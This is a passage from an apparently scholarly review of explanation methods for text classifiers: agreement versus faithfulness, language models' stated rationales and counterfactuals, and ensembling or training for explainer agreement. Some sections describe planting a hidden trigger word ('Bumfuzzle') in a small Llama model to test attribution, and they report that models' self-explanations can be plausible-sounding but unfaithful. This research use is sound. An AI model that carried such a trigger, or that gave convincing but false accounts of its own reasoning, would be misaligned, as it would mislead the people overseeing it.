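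These results come from one training run per setting, with made-up tokens that predicted the label perfectly. The evidence in an ordinary review is spread over several words that predict the label imperfectly, so even saliency and LIME may be less reliable there than in these tests.

### Networks whose workings are known

Lee and colleagues built the small networks in XAI-Units by hand, so they could calculate the scores an explainer should give. Like Bastings and colleagues, they measured each explainer's error rather than the agreement between explainers.

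Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all had zero error on two networks. One adds up weighted features, and in the other a switch changes the weight of another feature. Zero error means that a method's scores equal the expected ones, so the three methods agreed and were right on both networks.

On a network where a switch cancels another feature's effect, all three gradient-based methods had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for sampled Shapley values. Suppose a feature would add 1 point and the switch cancels it. Lee and colleagues expect a score of 1 for the feature and −1 for the switch. The gradient-based methods give both a score of 0, because the cancelled part of the network is inactive and passes no gradient back. The three methods almost certainly agree with each other here, but by Lee and colleagues' standard they are all wrong for the same reason.

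This standard is questionable, though, because it assumes that the researcher removes the switch before the feature. If the researcher removes the feature first, the output doesn't change, because the switch has already cancelled the feature. Removing the switch afterwards has no effect either, so both scores are 0, which the standard counts as errors. Shapley values average the two orders and give 0.5 and −0.5. Even someone who knows exactly how the network works therefore can't tell which scores are correct without first deciding what they should measure.

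Lee and colleagues also tested text. They trained a small version of Llama, an open language model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Their measure is roughly that word's share of all the positive attribution. They trained one version gently, to preserve its general abilities, and another more aggressively:

| Explainer | Gently trained | Aggressively trained |
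|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

All five explainers gave "Bumfuzzle" a small share of the attribution in the gently trained model, although the model responded to it reliably. They may all have been wrong, but the shares don't show which word each explainer ranked first. In a long prompt, a word with 8% of the attribution could still have the highest score.

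### Models with random weights

Another kind of test replaces some or all of a trained model's weights with random numbers. This removes what the model learned in training, so an explanation that reflects that learning should change. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned.

Zafar and colleagues made a similar comparison with untrained classification heads and found that KernelSHAP's rationales changed much more than saliency's. They didn't report whether different explainers agreed, so their results can't show whether explainers that agree also pass the test.

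The same idea could provide a baseline for explainer agreement. Suppose saliency and SmoothGrad share 60% of their top words on a trained classifier. If they also share 60% when the head's weights are random, their agreement can't be evidence of what the head learned. The agreement might come from the pretrained encoder or from the way both methods use gradients. If the overlap instead falls to chance level, the original agreement depended on training, although both explainers could still have marked the wrong words.

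Passing the test is weak evidence for an explainer. A program that gave every word a new random score each time would also pass, because its rationales for the two models would be unrelated.

### Comparing agreement with measured effects

A more direct study would compare agreement and faithfulness text by text. For each text, a researcher would measure how much two explainers' rationales overlap and how much removing each rationale's words changes the classifier's prediction. The researcher would then check whether the rationales are more faithful on texts where the explainers agree.

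A positive result would have at least two possible explanations. The explainers might correct for each other's errors, as in the calculation for independent explainers, or some texts might be easy. In "A superb film", nearly any explainer would mark "superb" and be right. In either case, conflicting rationales would be a useful warning that a text may be difficult. Establishing this would require a comparison across texts. Average results for whole methods can't replace that comparison and can show the opposite pattern, as with LIME's high consistency and poor faithfulness on tweets.

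In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared agreement with measured effects for whole methods rather than single texts, and studied a language model's internal features instead of words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity inside a model into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. They applied it to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the features.

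The researchers explained this classifier with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, and averaged each feature's scores over many sentences. The correlations between the three methods' rankings of 116 features ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. They then increased each feature's activity inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

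| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two correlations with size remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the correlations with direction was significant. The methods therefore agreed with each other better than they predicted what the features did. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement is not evidence of faithfulness.

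They also tried a linear classifier, for which the three methods are mathematically identical, so their perfect agreement was guaranteed and uninformative. Their shared scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with the direction. The classifier's raw weights, a simpler fourth explanation, did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

The study provides only limited evidence about faithfulness because SHAP explained the small classifier, while the effects were measured on GPT-2. A feature might help the classifier recognise a positive review but have no influence on whether GPT-2 prefers "wonderful". A perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier would then correlate poorly with the measured effects. The measured effects are also noisy. When the researchers made edits that should have changed a sentence's sentiment, GPT-2's preference moved in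 the expected direction in only 77% of the sentences that lost a sentiment word and 70% of those that gained a sentiment clause.

The result still shows that methods can agree quite well on a feature ranking that poorly predicts the effect of changing those features. To test whether this also holds for highlighted words, a researcher would have to explain a text classifier, delete words and measure the effect on the same classifier.

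### What disagreement shows

If two explainers make conflicting claims about the same quantity, we can tell that at least one is wrong, and both may be, even without knowing the true value. For example, two programs might estimate the Shapley value of "superb" for the same classifier, text, output and value function, and one might give 0.4 while the other gives 0.1.

Many apparent conflicts between explainers arise because they measure different quantities. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from saliency with the L2 norm, and the lowest from LIME and input times gradient. The norm ignores direction, while the other two give "eastwood" a negative score. The token may have a strong effect that counts against the predicted label, in which case all three explainers would be right. A developer who suspects that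 the classifier has learned to associate actors' names with a label could easily mistake these scores for a contradiction.

Jain and Wallace's argument about "waste" and "was" has a similar weakness. The two sets of attention weights conflict only if both describe the trained network. As Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply implies, the weights that highlight "was" belong to an altered network, so they don't contradict a claim about the original one.

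A real conflict between methods can expose an error that would go unnoticed if they agreed. On one of Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks, where a feature's zero value carries meaning, input times gradient had a mean squared error of 11.9, while every other method's was 0.004 or less. Someone who compared the methods would have noticed that input times gradient gave different scores, even without knowing the correct ones. The majority happened to be right on this network, but it would have been wrong if the other methods had shared a flaw.

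In the invented calculation with ten words, each explainer has a 0.60 probability of being right before anyone compares the two. If they disagree, this falls to 0.39 for each, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.23. These figures are the same whether the second explainer never copies the first or copies it half the time, because the two can disagree only on texts where no copying took place. A user who doesn't know how much two explainers have in common therefore can't tell how much evidence their agreement provides, but doesn't need to discount a disagreement about the top word, as long as both explainers claim to find the same thing.

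## Do language models' stated rationales agree with other explanations?

Stated rationales often match the words people mark, at least when a text has one or two obvious key words. They match attribution scores less reliably, and there is little evidence on whether different language models name the same words. Stated rationales are popular partly because, as Brandl and Eberle (2024) point out in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, they need neither gradients nor a complicated explainer.

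### How researchers obtain a stated rationale

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked a model only for a label, then asked which phrase had influenced it most. One film review reported hints that the film "could be a blast" and then dismissed them. Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, labelled the review negative and named "Alas, these are only hints." The researchers asked for as many phrases as human annotators had marked. This makes it easier to compare the model's rationale with the annotators', but the number also gives the model information that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

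The order in which a language model gives its label and supporting words matters because each word it generates depends on everything before it. Listing the words first may make them affect the label even if they would otherwise have played no part, whereas a list that comes after the label can't have influenced it.

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews, explaining either before or after it classified them. Some prompts asked it to score every word between −1 and 1, and others asked it to name only the most important words, about a fifth of the sentence.

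| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then scores | 88% |
| Scores, then label | 85% |
| Label, then top words | 83% |
| Top words, then label | 80% |

Accuracy fell even when ChatGPT gave the label before the explanation, so the longer instructions presumably changed some of the labels. Huang and colleagues conclude that the same model with a different prompt is effectively a different model. They therefore calculated occlusion and LIME scores with the same prompt that had produced the stated scores. They could not do this for the lists of top words, and they chose to ignore the difference in prompts.

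The researcher then has to find the named words in the text. Randl and colleagues gave the tokens in the first occurrence of each phrase a score of 1 and all other tokens a score close to 0. This can mark the wrong word. For example, the review above contains "Hints" in its first sentence and "hints" in its second. If the model had named only "hints", the program would have marked the word in the hopeful first sentence if it ignored capitalization, and in the disappointed second sentence otherwise.

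A model may also name words that are not in the text, such as "great acting" for "The plot drags but the acting is superb". Exact matching then finds no such phrase, so every token gets the same score and the correlation with any other explanation is undefined. Researchers can ask again, accept near matches or discard the answer. If they discard such answers, they measure agreement only for answers the model copied correctly, so they should report how many they discarded.

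### Why a stated rationale is not an attribution

An occlusion score comes from an experiment on the classifier. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a stated explanation has no such link to the earlier output, because the model generates it in another run. A model could name "superb" because people usually give such words as reasons, even if something else led it to the label.

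The argument shows only that a stated rationale can be wrong. When the second question follows in the same conversation, the model can still use the activations it computed for the review's words, which also fed into the label. The information may therefore be available, but nothing guarantees that the model uses it when it answers.

Huang and colleagues found a case where ChatGPT appeared to copy its word scores from the prompt. They had included a few example sentences with made-up word scores, hoping to get less rounded numbers. In one example, "great" had a score of 0.825 and "the" had a score of 0.033. ChatGPT then repeated exactly those scores for the two words in a new sentence. The scores are very unlikely to be the words' real contributions to the new label.

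### ChatGPT compared with occlusion and LIME

Without such examples, ChatGPT's stated scores did about as well as the other two explainers on faithfulness tests. The last column in the table shows the share of sentences whose label changed when the researchers deleted the highest-scoring word.

| Order and explainer | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Labels changed |
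|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Scores first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Scores first: stated scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Label first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Label first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Label first: stated scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

No explainer consistently scores best, and with only 100 sentences, most of the differences are too small to be meaningful. The lists of top words, which are closest to an ordinary stated rationale, had slightly better sufficiency than LIME (0.27 against 0.28 and 0.25 against 0.26) but clearly worse comprehensiveness (0.10 and 0.11 against 0.17 and 0.18). The listed words therefore supported the label by themselves about as well as LIME's did, but the label depended on them less.

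These tests had a serious weakness. Huang and colleagues could not see ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used the confidence it wrote in its answer, usually a round number such as 0.8. Deleting a single word left this number unchanged for 82.6% of words when the scores came first and for 54.5% when the label came first. In a sentence that called a film "One of the greatest" of its kind, deleting "greatest" lowered the confidence only from 0.9 to 0.8. After several more deletions had left "One of the , movies .", deleting "One" lowered it from 0.8 to 0.5.

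The stated scores were also coarse. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 2.72 different scores when the model gave the scores before the label, and 5.69 when it gave the label first. Most words were therefore tied with others, so the order of tied words in any full ranking is arbitrary.

Huang and colleagues found high disagreement between every pair of explainers, including occlusion and LIME, so stated scores were not unusual in disagreeing with the others. Much of the disagreement could come from ties and rounding. LIME's sampling may have added more, because the researchers used an average of only 183 altered copies per sentence, while the software's default is 5,000. Even so, LIME took about 20 minutes per sentence, whereas the model gave its stated scores along with the label. Stated scores are an attractive substitute if they are equally faithful, but a test that barely distinguishes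 between explainers is poor evidence that they are.

### Agreement with people and with gradients

Randl and colleagues compared stated rationales with human markings and with three explainers that use gradients or attention. They tested Llama 3 and two sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open models, on two tasks with 200 texts each. In the first task, the models named the type of hazard in the title of a food recall, where one or two phrases usually give the answer. In the second, they classified short extracts from film reviews, where the evidence is more spread out.

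On the food recalls, stated rationales correlated positively with both human markings and input times gradient for all three models. On the film reviews, they correlated with none of the three attribution methods. Some stated rationales were identical to the human markings, while others shared no words with them. On average, stated rationales still correlated more strongly with human markings than the attribution methods did. Part of that advantage may come from the format, because stated and human rationales both mark whole phrases, while the attribution methods give every token a different score and often score punctuation highly.

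Randl and colleagues think that the agreement with input times gradient is indirect. In their view, each explanation resembles what people mark, and the two resemble each other only for that reason. A partial correlation would test this. Write S for the stated rationale, A for the attribution scores and H for the human markings, with r for the correlation between two of them:

$$r_{SA\mid H} = \frac{r_{SA} - r_{SH}\,r_{AH}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SH}^2)(1-r_{AH}^2)}}$$

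If S and A correlate with the human markings at 0.6 and 0.5 and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and their partial correlation, controlling for the human markings, is 0. If they instead correlate at 0.45, the partial correlation is 0.22, so the human markings don't account for all of the agreement between S and A. The remaining agreement wouldn't prove that the stated rationale reflects the model's computation, because S and A might share words that a different annotator would have marked.

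The researchers also masked tokens in steps of 20%, starting with the most important, and recorded when the label changed. On food recalls, stated rationales and human markings were among the most faithful explanations. Randl and colleagues infer that stated rationales are faithful because they imitate human judgement. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the rationales accurately described what the models relied on. In a recall notice for salmonella, a person would mark the word "salmonella", and the model probably relies on it too.

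Masking has its own problems with chat models, because it partly measures the model's default answer to an unreadable text. When every token in a recall title was masked, the smallest Gemma model always answered "biological", so masking could not change its label on the 30% of texts to which it had already given that label. The larger Gemma model answered "foreign bodies" in 92% of cases, and Llama 3 replied in 83% of cases that the text was missing.

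*Mind the Gap* (Randl et al., 2025), a later study by the same group, covers models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and reaches much the same conclusion. It describes a model's list of supporting words as a "guess" at an explanation, based on the model's training data.

### Can newer models say what would change their answer?

Much of the recent work asks the model for a counterfactual instead of a list of words. The model rewrites the text with as few changes as possible, meant to change its own label. The researcher then runs the model on the new version, which makes it easy to check whether the label changes.

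Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs from e-SNLI. They count a counterfactual as faithful if it changes the label. The share of counterfactuals that did so had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. There are about six doublings between 1 and 70 billion parameters, so this trend implies a difference of roughly 70 percentage points between the smallest and largest models.

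The team also measured the share of edits that fell on words human annotators had marked. If a person marked "acting" and "superb" in the example sentence and the model changed "superb" and "is", the share would be 1/2. Across models, this share had a correlation of 0.78 with model size. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions.

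A flipped label shows that the edited text looks negative to the model, but not that the original label depended on the word that was changed. Suppose a classifier labels "superb acting, brilliant script" positive, and either adjective would be enough for that label. Deleting "superb" would change nothing, but replacing it with "dreadful" might well flip the label, because "dreadful" is strong evidence for a negative one. Larger models may simply be better at writing clearly negative text and at recognising it when they read it back. If edits written by one model flipped another model's label just as often, the flip rate would be little evidence that models can identify the reasons for their own labels.

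The most relevant result for stated rationales comes from a comparison of prompts. In one condition, the model first named the key evidence for its label and then edited it. These edits were smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked, but they flipped the label less often. In the abstract, Kalyvas and colleagues claim only that naming the evidence first did not consistently improve faithfulness. They think the prompt led the models to choose words that look like evidence. Alternatively, the named words may have been right but the edits too small. A third condition, in which the model wrote the counterfactual in the same conversation as the label, had the best flip rate in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task, where chance would give about seven.

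Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a similar tradeoff on tabular data in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. When asked for a counterfactual, models usually produced one that worked but changed the input far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, they tended to change too little, and the prediction stayed the same. A model that knew where its own answer would change could produce an edit that was both minimal and successful.

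A counterfactual can fail even when the model picked the right words. In the 2024 study by Randl and colleagues, Llama 3's counterfactuals changed its label on 94% of film reviews but only 29% of food recalls. On the recalls, Llama 3 often found the important word but replaced it with another hazard of the same class, such as "e. coli" for "salmonella". The Gemma models sometimes only bolded the word. Naming a target class in the prompt would probably have prevented many of these failures.

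*Mind the Gap* gets round the problem by generating many counterfactuals with more randomness and keeping those that change the label. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

rounded up, which is nine for q = 0.29. The method was 16 times faster than SHAP on average. But the evidence that a change matters then comes from running the classifier again, as it does in occlusion. The model's own account only suggests which changes to try.

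### Do different language models name the same words?

The closest measurement comes from *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which had several language models rate texts on qualities such as political risk and justify each rating. The average Jaccard overlap between the words in two models' justifications ranged from 0.15 to 0.31, depending on the quality. If two justifications have the same number of distinct words, this means roughly 26% to 47% of the words in each also appear in the other. A measure of similarity in meaning ranged from 0.41 to 0.73. Models sometimes gave different reasons for similar ratings, or similar reasons for very different ratings.

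These justifications were free text, so the figures only roughly measure agreement on highlighted words. Overlap can be low because two models describe the same phrase differently, or high because they share common words such as "the" and "company" while citing different evidence. Asking each model to copy out its three most important words would give a more useful comparison.

Huang and colleagues' paper includes at least some examples of one model's rationales under different prompts. In one, a film review praised a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". ChatGPT scored "wonderful" highest whether the scores or the label came first, but it gave "conflicted" −0.5 when the scores came first and 0.8 when the label did. Both prompts said that negative numbers meant negative sentiment, but the label-first prompt also asked how important each word was to the classification. ChatGPT may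 therefore have rated sentiment in one case and importance in the other.

The prompt's format can matter more than the order. For another sentence, ChatGPT named "rhythms", "experience" and "watch" as the top three words in both orders. When it scored every word instead, "inside" tied with "experience" for second place and "watch" scored lower than "film" and "subject", so the two top-three lists share only two words.

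A few examples can't show how common such differences are. This experiment also can't show how much a rationale varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly, because Huang and colleagues set ChatGPT to choose the most likely next word every time. Most people use chat models with some randomness, so they could get different words on a second try. There is little evidence on this kind of stability, but it would be fairly easy to collect by asking each question perhaps twenty times and measuring the overlap between the answers.

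### Shared habits or real reliance?

High agreement between language models would be hard to interpret because the models learn from much of the same text, including many reviews in which people explain why they liked a film. Developers then train them further on answers that people prefer, which probably favours reasons that sound convincing. Two models could both name "superb" because it is the obvious thing to say. Since the models share this source of error, asking ten more with similar training would add little evidence.

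For a single text, deleting words can separate the two possibilities, just as it can when LIME gives two classifiers different rationales. If models M and N both label "The plot drags but the acting is superb" positive and both name "superb", but N's probability for that label falls sharply only when "but" is deleted, then N's stated rationale is wrong even though it matches M's. Researchers should read the label's probability directly from the model, since the confidence a model writes in its answer may not change.

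Over many texts, researchers can check whether a model's named words describe that model better than they describe another one. Let C(M, N) be the average fall in M's probability after deleting the words that N named, with the same number of words from each model. The advantage of a model's own words is then

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[C(M,M) + C(N,N) - C(M,N) - C(N,M)\big]$$

Here are invented results for two models:

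| Words deleted | Fall for M | Fall for N |
|---|---|---|
| Named by M | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Named by N | 0.38 | 0.30 |

A is only 0.005, so each model's stated words describe the other model almost as well as the model that gave them. Comprehensiveness alone doesn't show this, because deleting the words has a large effect and so makes both rationales look faithful. If the falls of 0.38 and 0.31 were 0.12 and 0.10, A would be 0.24, which would be good evidence that each model can report something specific to itself.

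A value near zero can also occur when M and N depend on the same words and both name them correctly, because swapping the words then makes no difference. The test is therefore informative only on texts where occlusion, or another direct measurement, has already shown that the two models depend on different words. Researchers can do the same swap with counterfactuals by giving each model the edits that the other wrote and comparing the flip rates.

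A researcher could use a planted cue to separate the words a language model relies on from the words that sound convincing. The researcher would train one copy of the model to rely on a made-up word that no reader would regard as evidence, leave a second copy untrained on the cue, and ask both which words supported their labels. The second copy is needed because a model might name a strange word only because it stands out. If only the trained copy names the word, common ideas of what sounds convincing can't explain the answer.

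## Does making explanations agree make them more faithful?

Researchers have raised agreement between explainers by combining the explainers' scores, by training the classifier differently, and by scoring groups of features instead of individual features. None of these methods guarantees more faithful explanations, and few studies measured both agreement and faithfulness. Those that did mostly used tabular or image data, so there is very little evidence for text classifiers.

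### Averaging and shared errors

Suppose a classifier labels "superb acting throughout" positive only because of "superb", so the true scores of the three words are 1, 0 and 0. Three explainers score the words as follows. The last column is the sum of each explainer's squared differences from the true scores.

| Explainer | superb | acting | throughout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
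| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |

The average puts "acting" first because B and C make the same mistake and outweigh A. It also hides the conflict that would give someone who saw all three explanations a reason to investigate.

Averaging works better when explainers make different mistakes. If C had given its 0.8 to "throughout", the averages would be 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and "superb" would come first even though two of the three explainers were wrong.

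The squared errors follow a general rule. Let t be the true scores, φ_k the scores from explainer k, and φ̄ the average over n explainers:

$$\lVert\bar\phi - t\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\lVert\phi_k - t\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\lVert\phi_k - \bar\phi\rVert^2$$

In the example, the averaged explanation's squared error (0.72) equals the explainers' mean squared error (0.88) minus a measure of how much they disagree (0.16). The average's squared error can therefore never exceed the explainers' mean, and the more they disagree, the further below the mean it falls. The average can still be much worse than the best explainer, as it is here, and can still rank the wrong word first.

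The same arithmetic applies to infidelity, which is also an average squared error, so it is unsurprising when a combined explanation has lower infidelity than the typical explainer. Lower infidelity than the best explainer would be more impressive.

The rule also assumes that all the explainers are estimating the same true scores. Suppose a model adds 1 point only when three particular words are all present. An explainer that removes one word at a time gives each word a score of 1, while an explainer that tests each word alone gives it 0. The average is 0.5, although the Shapley value is 1/3. Each original score has a clear meaning, but it is hard to say what the 0.5 measures.

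### Giving some explainers more weight

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, gave more weight to explainers that agreed with the others. In the example, this would make the error worse. If agreement means having the same top word, and each explainer also counts as agreeing with itself, B and C get twice A's weight. The combined scores become 0.32, 0.68 and 0. (AGREE averages ranks instead of scores, but "acting" would pull further ahead in the same way.)

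The team tried several measures of agreement, including a new one based on whether two explainers treat the same examples as similar. They tested five explainers on neural networks trained on eight datasets, two of them text (film reviews and spam messages). They then used the combined explanations to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a text according to the five most similar texts. The results below are for explanations of single texts.

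| Weights used | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Plain average of ranks | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| AGREE with the new measure | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Deep-SHAP alone | 0.70 | 0.86 |

With the new measure, AGREE matched or beat the plain average on seven of the eight datasets, but on film reviews it did slightly worse than Deep-SHAP alone. Pirie and colleagues call these results fidelity, which is misleading because good weights help the nearest-neighbour classifier find similar texts whether or not the neural network relied on the same words.

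The weights are also puzzling. The most important feature has rank 1, so using average ranks as weights would give the least important features the most influence. The paper doesn't mention reversing the ranks, though the program may have done so.

Pirie (2025), in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, describes a later version that weights explainers by robustness. It gradually changes an input towards another example of the same class that lies near the boundary with a different class. An explainer gets a high weight if its explanation changes at about the same rate as the input. This is a sensible check for erratic scores, but an explainer that scored words by their length might also pass, even though its scores would not depend on the model.

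Pirie used infidelity to compare this weighted average with the plain mean, the median and the single most robust explanation. The weighted average and the plain mean did best. They performed similarly when the robustness scores were equal, as they must, because equal weights turn the weighted average into the plain mean. The paper summarises doctoral work and gives no figures for the comparison. It describes applications to an oil and gas dataset and to images of newborns in pain, so it doesn't show that the method works for text.

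### Voting on image explanations

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, asked when combining explainers works. They used ten explainers to find the 20 most important patches of an image, then combined the rankings by averaging or by one of four voting rules. One of these rules, the Borda count, gives each patch points according to its place in each ranking.

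The voting rules have theoretical support if the explainers' errors are independent and their rankings follow a particular pattern of noise:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)\big)$$

Here π is an explainer's ranking, π* is the true ranking, d is the distance between them, and γ controls how quickly a ranking becomes less likely as d grows. The researchers compared voting with all ten explainers to voting with a smaller set whose rankings roughly fitted this pattern.

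They masked the chosen patches and measured how well the classifier still performed. Lower values are better, because they mean the explanation found patches the classifier needed. These results are for a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet photographs and on DermaMNIST, a set of medical images:

| How they combined explanations | ImageNet, all explainers | ImageNet, filtered | DermaMNIST, all explainers | DermaMNIST, filtered |
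|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The best single explanation scored 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.52 on DermaMNIST. Plain averaging did worse on both datasets, and every filtered vote did better. But on a related measure based on predicted labels, the best single explanation beat all four filtered votes on ImageNet (0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43).

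This is some of the better evidence that combining explainers can improve faithfulness, but it's less clear that the noise pattern is the reason. Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues used the combined ranking in its place. Their filter can check whether explainers cluster around their consensus, but not whether that consensus is right. In the invented example, B and C would cluster perfectly around the wrong word. Xu and colleagues also don't say how they ordered the explainers before keeping the top few. If they ordered them by performance, the gain might come just from dropping poor explainers.

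Xu and colleagues also report no meaningful difference between models trained on separate parts of the data and models trained on the same data. But two gradient methods can share a weakness whatever data the models are trained on, so this experiment doesn't test the kind of shared error that averaging can't remove.

### Training a text classifier so that explainers agree

In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, the most relevant study of text, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) changed how the classifier learns but not the explainers. A BiLSTM or a transformer turns each word's embedding into a hidden state, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. The researchers suspected that hidden states in the same text become too similar, which makes it hard for an explainer to trace the prediction back to particular words.

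They tried two penalties during training. One, called tying, keeps each hidden state h close to the embedding e of its own word. For a text of T words, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i - e_i\rVert^2$$

The other, called conicity, penalises hidden states that point in nearly the same direction as their average. The researchers compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP on four datasets, with five training runs for each setting. The agreement figures are averages of Kendall's tau over all pairs of explainers:

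| Classifier and task | Tau, normal training | Tau, conicity | Tau, tying | F1, normal training | F1, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, subjective or objective | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DistilBERT, question type | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BiLSTM, subjective or objective | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
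| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| BiLSTM, question type | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight cases and lowered F1 by at most three points. Conicity was less reliable and barely raised agreement for DistilBERT outside the subjectivity task. Even with tying, agreement on DistilBERT was low, with an average tau of at most 0.36.

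Jukić and colleagues did not measure whether the four explainers became more faithful. Instead, they argue indirectly that because both penalties were already known to make attention more faithful, unfaithful attention and disagreement between explainers probably have the same cause. Researchers have sometimes judged attention by its agreement with other explainers, which weakens this argument. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes most explainers are close to the truth, which they couldn't verify.

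Jukić and colleagues also found that explainers agreed less on texts the classifier learned easily. On SST-2 with normal training, the average Pearson correlation between explainers was 0.24 for sentences the model classified correctly after all five rounds of training, and 0.36 for those it got right after only two or three. They suggest that an easy text often contains so much evidence for its label that small changes barely affect the prediction, which leaves gradient methods with little to measure.

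### Making agreement part of the training target

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, rewarded agreement directly. During training, they compared the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients and penalised the network when the two differed. Written so that more agreement lowers the loss, their target is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\big[1 - \mu s - (1-\mu)p\big]$$

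Here ℓ_task is the usual loss for wrong predictions, s and p are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the two explanations, λ sets the importance of agreement, and μ divides it between the two correlations. (The paper prints the correlations with a plus sign, which would reward disagreement.)

The data were three tables with six or seven features each, on bank marketing, California housing and electricity. On the housing data, training for agreement raised the share of feature pairs that the gradient and Integrated Gradients put in the same order from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between explainers not used in training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points as agreement improved.

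The researchers had no true scores to compare with, so they added random features that could not help prediction. LIME put at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of the electricity examples before the change and 9.1% after. The largest drop was for SmoothGrad on the bank data, from 43.1% to less than 1%.

This shows that the explainers didn't reach agreement by producing nonsense, but it's weaker evidence that they became more faithful. A network can fit accidental patterns in random features, so an explainer that gives such a feature a high score may be right. The new networks may have relied less on random features. The test also can't show whether the explainers ranked the useful features correctly.

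Training for agreement also made the networks more nearly linear. The easiest way to make Integrated Gradients match the gradient at the input is to keep the gradient constant along the path, as it is in a linear network. But linearity can't fully explain the agreement, because agreement hardly improved when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

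### The new explanations describe a new model

Averaging explanations changes only the explanation, while training for agreement produces a different classifier. Explanations can then be perfectly faithful to the new classifier and still be wrong about the original.

For example, the invented model for "not bad, fun" gives 0.6 points for "fun" and 1.0 for "not" and "bad" together. Training for agreement could replace it with a model that gives 0.5 for "not", 0.5 for "bad" and 0.6 for "fun". Both models score the full text 1.6. Removing each word, computing Shapley values and scoring each word alone all give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 for the new model, so the explainers agree completely.

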